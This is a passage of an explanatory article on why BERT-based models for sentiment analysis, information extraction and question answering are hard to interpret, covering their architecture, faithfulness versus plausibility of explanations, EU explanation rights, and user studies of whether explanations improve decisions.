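# Interpretability of BERT-based models in information extraction and question answering, and why they remain opaque

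## What is a BERT-based model, and what would it mean to interpret one?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word in a text. A small extra component turns those numbers into the output a task needs, such as a judgement of whether a review is favourable (sentiment analysis), names and relations for a database (information extraction), or the words in a passage that answer a question (extractive question answering). In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported the best results up to that time on eleven language tasks with this one design. Variants such as RoBERTa, SpanBERT and ModernBERT followed. A BERT-based model is any encoder in this family, usually one trained further on a single task.

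Anyone can download such a model and look at every number in it. Interpretability researchers try to use those numbers to explain why the model gave a particular answer, which is much harder. Following one input through the model makes the difficulty easier to see.

### One question on its way through the network

Devlin and colleagues published BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million learned parameters, or weights. BERT-large has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. BERT-base is enough to explain how the model works.

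The example comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the paragraph, collecting 107,785 question-answer pairs. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) uses the SQuAD question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?" as an illustration. The passage first lists detention among the most common school punishments in several countries, including the UK, Ireland and Singapore, then describes what detention involves. The answer is "detention", which occurs three times in the passage.

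A program first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, splitting rare words into several pieces. The question and passage go in as a single sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator token between the two. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and van Aken and colleagues set the limit at 384 for SQuAD. Each token starts out as the sum of three learned vectors of 768 numbers each: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the question or the passage. At this stage the three occurrences of "detention" differ only in position.

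Twelve layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer consists of self-attention, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both come from the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Their formula for one attention head is

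$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value, all of length $d_k$ (64 in BERT-base). The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are these queries, keys and values. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, so that well-matched pairs get high scores. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{64}=8$, because large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average all the values.

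Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "punishment" in the question has a scaled score of 2 with "punishments" in the passage, 1 with "detention" and 0 with "Singapore", ignoring all other tokens. Softmax converts these scores to attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of this head's output for "punishment" comes from "punishments". Each head produces one weight for every ordered pair of tokens. A single question with an input of 384 tokens therefore produces 147,456 weights per head, or about 21 million across the 144 heads of BERT-base.

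The 12 heads of a layer run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end (12 × 64 = 768) and multiplies the result by another matrix. The feed-forward network then expands each token's vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks it back to 768. Attention and the feed-forward network each have a residual connection, which means the layer adds the part's output to its input and rescales the sum. A token's vector is therefore roughly a running total that each layer updates.

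A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. Because each token can draw on tokens to its left and right (GPT models of the same period allowed only the left), the three "detention" tokens soon have different hidden states that reflect their contexts.

Of the model's 110 million parameters, about 23 million are in the vocabulary table (30,000 × 768). Each of the 12 layers has about 2.4 million in its attention matrices and 4.7 million in its feed-forward network, which makes 85 million across the layers. The feed-forward network therefore holds two thirds of each layer's weights, although discussions of how Transformers work focus mostly on attention.

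### Where the weights come from

Devlin and colleagues set the weights in two stages. The first, pre-training, used text without human labels, with 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and the model had to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. The program replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues varied the replacements to reduce the mismatch between training and use, since the mask token never appears when people use the model. During pre-training, the model also had to predict whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

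During pre-training, the network's hidden states come to represent whatever helps it fill in missing words. Nobody programs in what a noun is, or that Ireland is a country, and no designer chooses or records what the hidden states represent.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, and it adjusts all the weights, including those in the lowest layers. It takes little compute; Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning a SQuAD model takes around 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised chips. Each task gets its own copy of the model, which starts from the same pre-trained weights, and nobody specifies in advance how much fine-tuning will change them.

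### Four ways to get an answer out

The output head, a thin layer on top of the final hidden states, differs between tasks. It is unrelated to attention heads.

To label a whole text, for example as having positive or negative sentiment, the head uses only the final hidden state of the classification token. It multiplies that vector by a learned matrix with one row per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

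Named entity recognition, the task of finding names and sorting them into types such as person or place, needs a label for every word. The head classifies each word from the hidden state of its first token. Researchers score this kind of extraction by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision $P$ is the share of the extracted items that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the items really present that the model found:

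$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tagger that marks ten names, eight of them correctly, in a text that contains sixteen has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either proportion is low, so a model can't get a good score by marking everything or by marking only the easy cases. (Papers usually multiply by 100.)

In relation extraction, the model has to label the link between two entities. A sentence about Brian Kernighan working at Bell Labs alongside the Unix creators Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie contains five names, and so ten possible pairs, and the model needs some indication of which pair to label. *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) compared six ways of handling this with BERT-large. The best method inserted marker tokens at the start and end of each entity, then joined the final hidden states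 of the two start markers and classified the result. On TACRED, a standard relation benchmark, this gave a development F1 of 70.1, compared with 23.4 for plain text with a head on the classification token. The gap is large given that the 24 layers were left as they were, and only the entity markers and the choice of output tokens differed.

Extractive question answering uses a head with only two learned vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. If $T_i$ is the final hidden state of token $i$, its start score is the dot product $S\cdot T_i$, and the probability that the answer starts there is

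$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

End scores work the same way with $E$. A span from token $i$ to token $j$ scores $S\cdot T_i+E\cdot T_j$, and the model returns the span with the highest score among those that don't end before they start. Here are made-up scores for five tokens of the detention passage, in the order in which they occur:

| Token | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
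| "detention", opening sentence | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| "punishments", opening sentence | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Saturday", in "Saturday detention" | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| "detention", in "Saturday detention" | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| "detention", in "During detention" | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first "detention" on its own scores 6.0 + 5.5 = 11.5. "Saturday detention" scores 3.5 + 4.0 = 7.5. The long stretch from the first "detention" to the second scores 10.0, which is closer than one might like, but the single word wins. (For SQuAD 2.0, a later version with unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues treat the classification token as a "no answer" span and compare its score with the best real one.)

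Rajpurkar and colleagues score such answers in two ways. Exact match measures whether the predicted text is identical to one of the human answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 measures how many tokens they share. If the model had returned "Saturday detention", one of its two tokens would be right ($P=0.5$) and the whole reference answer would be covered ($R=1$), so its F1 would be 0.67 and its exact match 0. F1 is the more lenient measure, included because people also disagree about where an answer ends. Human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the mismatches mostly involved inessential words. The method is still used, and *BOS Summary* (2026) applies it to QuAC, another extractive benchmark.

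This scoring compares only text, so a model that picked the third "detention", from a sentence about sitting quietly in a classroom, would also get full marks. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model used the sentence about the UK and Ireland. Examining the head doesn't help, because it has only 1,536 weights and almost all the computation that leads to the right span happens in the layers below.

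### Reading models before BERT

Earlier question-answering networks were easier to inspect. In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) built BiDAF from six layers, each with an assigned job. The first layer turns each word's spelling into a vector, and the second looks up an existing vector for the word. The third adjusts these vectors to reflect the surrounding words, handling the question and the passage separately. An attention layer then combines the question and passage, a modeling layer processes the result, and an output layer picks the start and end of the answer.

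The model compares the question with the passage in one known place, a table of numbers $\mathbf{S}_{tj}$ that gives the similarity between passage word $t$ and question word $j$. For the detention question, an inspector could look up how strongly "punishments" in the passage matched "punishment" in the question. Seo and colleagues also tested parts of the model by removing them. Removing the attention from passage words to question words lowered F1 on the SQuAD development set from 77.3 to 67.7, and removing attention in the other direction lowered it to 73.7. They checked the layer that adjusts words to context by listing nearest neighbours. "When" is close to "after" and "he" going into the layer, and close to years such as 1945 and 1991 coming out.

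BiDAF was not transparent, though. Its 2.6 million parameters were learned, like BERT's, and Seo and colleagues' account of how the attention and modeling layers divide the work is a hypothesis. The design determines what information each layer receives and passes on, but experiments are needed to show what the layer has learned to do with that information. Still, the experimenter starts with a short list of layers to examine and a guess about what each one does.

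BERT's layers have no predefined roles. All 12 layers of BERT-base have the same design, and the question and passage pass through them together. Devlin and colleagues present this as a simplification, because self-attention over the joined text both encodes the two texts and compares them, which earlier systems did separately. It also performs better, with a development F1 of 88.5 for BERT-base. But the comparison of "punishment" with "punishments" might now take place in any of 144 attention heads, or be spread across many of them. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) give this absence of predefined roles, along with the number of parameters and non-linear steps, as a reason why BERT is hard to interpret for question answering. They had to infer from measurements what each layer contributes.

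Vaswani and colleagues had been more hopeful, suggesting that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" because some heads in their translation system seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

### What would count as an interpretation

Ramnath and colleagues call a model a black box if nobody knows how it arrived at its prediction. BERT-based models are opaque in a similar sense when there is no explanation of how they reach their outputs that is both accurate and understandable to people. Interpretability is the degree to which people can get such an explanation. BERT is opaque in this sense even though Google published its code and weights.

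An interpretation must be both true of the model and understandable to a person, and it can meet one condition without the other. A complete printout of the multiplications and additions that led to "detention" would be true of the model, but no person could follow it. It is more tempting to give an explanation that is easy to follow but false. For example, someone might highlight "common punishments", "UK" and "Ireland" in the passage as the model's grounds, and readers would find this convincing because a person would use these words. But if the model had in fact picked the first noun in the passage, the explanation would be false.

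The field distinguishes the *faithfulness* of an interpretation from its *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the interpretation is to humans. The paper warns against conflating the two, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. It treats pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical problem.

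An explanation's plausibility is easy to test by asking people. Its faithfulness is harder to test because that requires some independent knowledge of what the model computed, and researchers who already knew this fully would not need the explanation.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the model answered "detention" for this question and passage. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, such as whether it generally finds answers by matching words between question and passage. A local explanation can be correct without applying to other inputs, and even a global explanation that holds for most inputs can be wrong about the particular answer someone is disputing.

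Post-hoc methods try to explain a finished model, whereas some researchers build models whose structure is meant to be readable from the start. Most work on BERT is post hoc. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) tabulate eight methods for encoder-only models like BERT. All eight are post hoc, and five explain only individual outputs.

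Such methods most often show the user highlighted words. The method gives each input token a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output, and colours the text accordingly. Palikhe and colleagues describe such a system for a BERT model that detects fake news, where each word's weight shows how far it pushes the prediction towards "fake". Highlighting is quick to read, but it doesn't show how the model combined the words. In the detention question, "UK" and "Ireland" might both be highlighted, but the user couldn't tell whether the model connected them with "punishments" or just matched them to the same words in the passage.

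Another form is a description of the model's parts, such as which head links verbs to their objects or which layers hold information about entity types. To get one, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and tests what information they hold. These descriptions come closest to what BiDAF's designers had on paper before training. However, they only identify what information the model contains, and a hidden state can contain information that plays no part in the answer.

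People find a written reason the most natural form of explanation, such as "the passage lists the UK and Ireland among the countries where detention is common". BERT can't produce one because its heads output labels and positions. Someone has to add a separate text generator and train it on human-written explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses this arrangement as its example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The generator learns to write what a person would have said, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to the computation that picked the span.

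## Why is interpretability considered critical for these tasks, and do explanations help in practice?

People want explanations for the outputs of BERT-based models mainly because someone acts on those outputs, often without seeing the source text. The mistakes people worry about, and the explanations that might reveal them, differ between sentiment analysis, information extraction and question answering.

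### What can go wrong in each task

Companies use sentiment analysis to research their markets, and scientists in many fields use it to study people through what they write. Both care much more about the total than about any single review or post. Random mistakes in both directions largely cancel out, but mistakes in one direction don't. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of the posts in each of two towns favour some policy, and that a model labels 90% of the posts correctly in both. In the first town, the errors fall equally on both sides, so the measured support is 60%. In the second, every error is a favourable post in the local dialect that the model labels as unfavourable, so the measured support is 50%. A researcher would report a ten-point difference in opinion that doesn't exist, and the accuracy figures wouldn't reveal the error. An explanation might reveal it by showing that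 dialect words push the model towards "unfavourable".

Biases of this general kind occur in practice. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) points to cases in hiring, medical diagnostics and financial services, and notes that large training sets may contain historical or societal biases.

In information extraction, the danger is that errors go unnoticed. Many systems work as a pipeline, in which one model finds the names and a second classifies the relation between each pair. *A Comprehensive Survey on Relation Extraction* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2023) describes how mistakes in the first step carry over into the second. If a system finds each name 90% of the time and then gets the relation right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, a complete record is correct only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 65% of the time. Fewer errors carry over in models that do both steps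 jointly.

Relation extraction produces a database row with two names and a relation. The row typically leaves out the source sentence and any sign that another relation scored almost as high. A doctor's note that a patient's father had diabetes can become a record that the patient has it. A contract that ends in March unless either party objects can be recorded without that condition. Zhao and colleagues list knowledge graphs and question answering among the uses of extracted relations, so a wrong row may later be used to answer someone's question.

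An extractive question-answering model returns a position in a passage, so a user who has the passage can check the answer, but most users don't have it. Open-domain systems first search a large collection such as Wikipedia for a suitable passage, and a voice assistant may read out only the answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe asking a system how many teams play in baseball's National League. It answered 30, the total for both major leagues (the National League has 15), and a user who heard only that answer would have no reason to doubt it.

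### Developers, experts and the people affected

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, sort the demand for interpretability by who is asking. Developers want to know why a model fails so that they can fix it, and they can use almost any kind of information, including what a single neuron does. A physician wants to know about the patient in front of her, which calls for a local explanation. A scientist who uses a model to study people wants a global one. (One group that interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts came away with boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.)

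To see which explanation methods people use in practice, Calderon and Reichart retrieved more than 14,000 papers and had a language model select and label about 2,000 relevant ones. Explanations of a model's internal parts were rare outside language-processing research. Researchers in other fields preferred general-purpose tools such as LIME and SHAP, which score the input words. They probably chose these tools because the software is easy to use. Much of the research on BERT's layers and heads therefore serves developers, and other groups hardly use it.

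Experts who check a model's output also have limited time. Mohammadi and colleagues stress that explanations in healthcare have to fit into physicians' work without disrupting it. An explanation saves a physician no time if checking it takes as long as reading the patient's notes.

Someone contesting a decision is in a harder position than either. They are asking about one past output, they usually can't run the model themselves, and the explanation comes from an organisation that wants its decision to stand. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could persuade them to drop a justified complaint.

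### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is an automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

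Article 15 of the GDPR is a firmer basis for a right to explanation than Article 22, which doesn't mention explanations, or Recital 71, which does but isn't binding. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to the person's data. The court added that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. By that standard, publishing BERT's 110 million weights wouldn't satisfy the law.

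Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education, credit, policing, migration and justice. Critical infrastructure is also on that list, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

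The date from which people can use Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (for Annex III) and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. In practice, people will probably be able to rely on it only from December 2027.

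A model that only extracts information often falls outside both provisions when considered on its own, because it fills in a field and the decision comes later. The AI Act also exempts Annex III systems that perform a narrow procedural task without significant risk, and Recital 53 gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

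Suppose a BERT-based model copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table, and a second program uses the table to rank the applicants. The ranking program is high-risk, and a rejected applicant could ask the employer what role it played. The extraction model would be part of that explanation if, for instance, it misread a date and so introduced a two-year gap into the data used for ranking. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on the score. A model that turns bank statements into an income figure might also qualify if lenders simply followed the figure.

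Both laws require something a layperson can use to challenge a decision, but not an account of what happens in each layer. Researchers can test whether explanations of a model's outputs help laypeople spot errors.

### Better decisions, or only more trust

In early experiments, people who received a model's recommendation with an explanation made better decisions than people on their own. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that the models in those experiments were far better at the task than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the model alone 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%, so people would have done better by copying all of the model's answers.

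A little algebra shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a task has two options, the model is right with probability $p$, and explanations make people follow the model in an extra share $d$ of cases, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy then changes by

$$dp-d(1-p)=d(2p-1)$$

With $p=0.87$ and $d=0.2$, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points even though people are no better at noticing errors. With $p=0.5$, the same increase in trust does not change accuracy.

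Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of the experiment. For sentiment analysis, participants judged 50 reviews of beers or books with help from a RoBERTa model that was right on 84% of them. All assisted groups saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw highlights from LIME, which estimates each word's influence by testing the model on altered copies of the text.

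People working alone scored 82% on the beer reviews, people shown the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw highlights for the predicted label scored 88%. The difference between the last two isn't statistically significant ($p=0.24$), and the result was the same on the book reviews. Accuracy didn't improve significantly even when one of the researchers highlighted the most convincing phrases by hand.

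The LSAT part of the study used 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. RoBERTa answered 65% of them correctly and people 67%. No automatic method produced sensible explanations for these questions, so the researchers condensed some from a preparation book and wrote their own supporting arguments for the wrong options. These explanations had no connection to RoBERTa's computation, so the experiment tested how plausible explanations affect people. Showing them didn't raise overall accuracy beyond the level reached when people saw only RoBERTa's confidence ($p=0.64$).

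On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's preferred answer helped people when it was correct and hurt them when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the beer reviews, even though RoBERTa was right on 42 reviews and wrong on only 8, so the average wrong recommendation must have hurt much more than the average right one helped. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes and participants learned to ignore the model's recommendations.

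Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both labels whenever the model was unsure. They then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but people weren't more accurate overall.

### Where there was room to help

A result in decision theory makes the failure on sentiment less surprising. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define $R$ as the best expected score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach with given information. Let $X$ be the text, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation that a program calculates from the two. Then

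$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader, who could have worked it out from what they already had. It can help real readers by pointing to something in the text that they would have missed, so how much it can help depends on how much they miss.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews and estimated that explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They also calculated how much information the explanations could have added to people's own judgements, and found close to nothing for almost every type of explanation. Running this calculation beforehand would have predicted the result.

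Explanations had more room to improve accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews, because people's unaided accuracy was close to chance. In a reanalysis of an experiment on that task, LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 points, but random highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the gain therefore required no information about the model. Perhaps the coloured words made people read more slowly, though the experiment can't show whether this happened.

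González and colleagues found clearer benefits in open-domain question answering. Their system, a retriever and a reader built on BERT, searched Wikipedia for answers to real Google queries. They picked questions so that exactly half of the system's answers were right, so participants could not gain by simply trusting it more. In each of seven conditions, 75 crowdworkers went through 40 questions and accepted or rejected each answer, earning 15 cents for accepting a correct one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. González and colleagues calibrated the system's confidence figures to match how often it was right, and participants in the explanation conditions saw these figures along with the explanations.

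| What participants got with the answer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, spoken | 57.2% |
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% |
| Source paragraph, spoken | 70.4% |
| Human-written summary, spoken | 71.3% |
| Source sentence, spoken | 75.6% |
| Source sentence, on screen | 74.7% |
| Source paragraph, on screen | 77.6% |

The spoken source sentence significantly outperformed confidence alone, by 7.5 points. The whole paragraph worked well on a screen but badly through a speaker, where nearly 65% of listeners found it too long. People accepted 40% of wrong answers with confidence alone, 34% with the spoken sentence and 30% with the paragraph on screen. So in this case explanations improved people's judgement and didn't merely increase their trust.

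The study's design somewhat favours the explanations. González and colleagues left out questions where the answer was right but the source text did not support it, which real users will encounter. They also did not test confidence alone on screen, so the large advantage of the on-screen paragraph partly reflects reading rather than listening.

González and colleagues suggest that the source text helped because it gave people new information. A highlighted word in a review is one they have already read, whereas a sentence from Wikipedia may contain a fact they didn't know. This reading is plausible, but it is awkward for interpretability because the source sentence shows where the answer came from, not why the model chose that span over others. People used the sentence to check whether the answer was correct, which they could have done without understanding BERT.

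Even this kind of check fails systematically. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Anthony of Padua with 37% confidence and quoted a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. Many people accepted the answer, although the sentence has nothing to do with adoption. Such merely plausible evidence accounted for 60–65% of the errors. Another 30–35% came from overlapping words, which misled both the model and the people. In the baseball question, for example, the source sentence included "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" before mentioning the American League and 15 teams in each.

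More elaborate explanations were not obviously better. In *QED* (2020), raters judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, some with annotations that linked the question to the source sentence phrase by phrase. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand to imitate a model that reasons this way. González and colleagues describe the raters' improvement in accuracy as marginal.

### Experiments since 2025

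Recent experiments mostly use large language models, which write out reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. They varied whether its answer was right, whether it explained the answer with supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than on wrong answers with no explanation.

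This fits the earlier results. Kim and colleagues point out that the supporting details explain why the answer is supposedly correct, but may not reflect how the model reached it. These details resemble the hand-written LSAT arguments and have a similar effect.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers, that people valued evidence most. Each participant saw eight claims with a language model's verdict and confidence, and could open the two documents behind each verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information whether or not the model was right and whether or not they got an explanation. But those who got a written explanation consulted the documents less often, so explanations can draw people away from the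 source they find most useful.

Easy access probably mattered, since the documents were one click away on the same page. Warren and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, people opened any of them only 22–28% of the time.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) covers a simpler case, predictions from tables of census and student data. Over 6,400 trials, the style of explanation affected how often people followed the model ($p=0.03$) but had no detectable effect on their accuracy ($p=0.44$). People followed the model more often when the explanation was neutral or mildly persuasive, but the increase was smaller when it was extremely persuasive.

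### Can people predict the model?

One might object that all these experiments measure the wrong thing, because an explanation is supposed to help people understand a model, and better decisions are a further step. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding directly by asking people to predict what a model would do. (This is Mohit Bansal; the study of human-AI teams is by Gagan Bansal.) The 32 participants, all students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses.

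In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new examples. They then studied the original 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted what the model would do after some words had changed, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was right on half of the examples and wrong on the other half, so guessing the true label didn't help.

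For movie reviews, students started at about 63%. LIME added 1 percentage point and the best of the five methods added 3.8, with uncertainty of around 10 points either way. None of these gains was significant. On a table of census data, LIME added 11 points. The text model was an LSTM, an older kind of network than BERT. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit for text.

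An example shows why text is harder. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict whether the rating would change if the sentence became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". It did change, but the students had only LIME's weights for the original sentence. Those weights were tiny for five words, including the three that were replaced, so nothing in the explanation suggested that replacing them would flip the output.

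Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether the explanations helped them. González and colleagues found much the same. At least 80% of participants in every condition with confidence or an explanation found the responses helpful, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 78%. This makes it hard to know how to use people's preferences when designing explanations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants disliked word highlighting, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". The request is reasonable, but explanations of this kind made people trust wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

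Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers now have a language model predict another model's outputs instead. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted better when it was given the most influential sentence, while single words made almost no difference or made its predictions worse. This pattern resembles the human results, but it may not mean much, because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models used this way gave the same prediction 77–90% of the time across different prompts, including one with no explanation. On sentiment tasks, they mostly worked out the sentiment themselves, which Hase and Bansal's balanced design was meant to prevent.

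### Could testing do the job instead?

If explanations help so unreliably, perhaps people should ask for something else, as the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2019), before most of these experiments. She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technique achieves interpretability. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that there are other ways to reach those goals. Treating the lack of an interpretation as the problem rules out these other solutions.

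For BERT-based models, the obvious alternative is validation, which means testing on labelled examples that the model hasn't seen. One can check whether a sentiment model treats a dialect unfairly by comparing its errors on posts with and without the dialect, without looking inside the model. Calderon and Reichart, who are sympathetic to interpretability, accept that a regulator may need only such a comparison, though they count it as interpretability under a very broad definition. The user experiments also support Krishnan. A calibrated confidence figure is the model's own score for its answer, rescaled to match how often the model is right. Rescaling requires labelled examples but no knowledge of how the model works. The figure still did as well as highlights in sentiment analysis and accounted for more than half of the best improvement in question answering.

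The main reply is that validation only catches problems somebody thought to test for. In the example of the two towns, a researcher who suspects the dialect can test for it in an afternoon, but one who doesn't will just see 90% accuracy in both towns. If a test set is collected in the same way as the training data, a model can score well by using a cue that works in both and fails elsewhere. Looking at what the model relies on is one way to find out which test to run. On this view, researchers use interpretability to identify possible problems and validation to confirm them, so an explanation can be useful even if it is only roughly faithful.

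There is limited evidence for this use. Guo and colleagues trained two Transformers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and measured how well a judge could tell them apart. Explanations based on five internal features raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the features contained enough information for a considerably larger gain. But the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which raises doubts about the result. The experiments with human users provide little evidence about this use, because they showed laypeople single outputs and didn't ask developers to look for faults.

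The second reply is that a model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it was right about a particular person. A model that is right 95% of the time may still have confused a patient with her father. Krishnan's side reasonably responds that someone can reread the doctor's note and correct the entry. For a single extracted fact, that will often be enough, and quicker than analyzing the model. Rereading works less well when there is no agreed answer to look up. If a program ranks an applicant low partly because of the tone of her cover letter, rereading the letter won't tell her what counted against her. She needs an explanation that accurately describes how the program ranked her.

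## What do high benchmark scores show about how these models reach their answers?

BERT became well known through its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test examples with known answers. A score measures how often a model gives those answers, not how it finds them. So researchers also edit the test examples and check whether the output changes as it should.

### The scores that made BERT famous

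The best-known result was on SQuAD, where Devlin and colleagues reached a test F1 of 93.2. Their system combined seven BERT-large models and had extra training on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset. The leaderboard listed human answers at 91.2, which is higher than Rajpurkar and colleagues' original figure. A single BERT-large model with the same extra training scored 91.8, about level with the best earlier ensemble at 91.7. On SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer, BERT-large raised the best score from 78.0 to 83.1 but stayed below the human score of 89.5.

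On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, BERT-large raised the best accuracy from 93.2% to 94.9%. On CoNLL-2003, a standard test of named entity recognition in news text, it scored 92.8, slightly below an earlier system's 93.1. Relation extraction was much further from solved, with Baldini Soares and colleagues reaching an F1 of 70.1 on TACRED.

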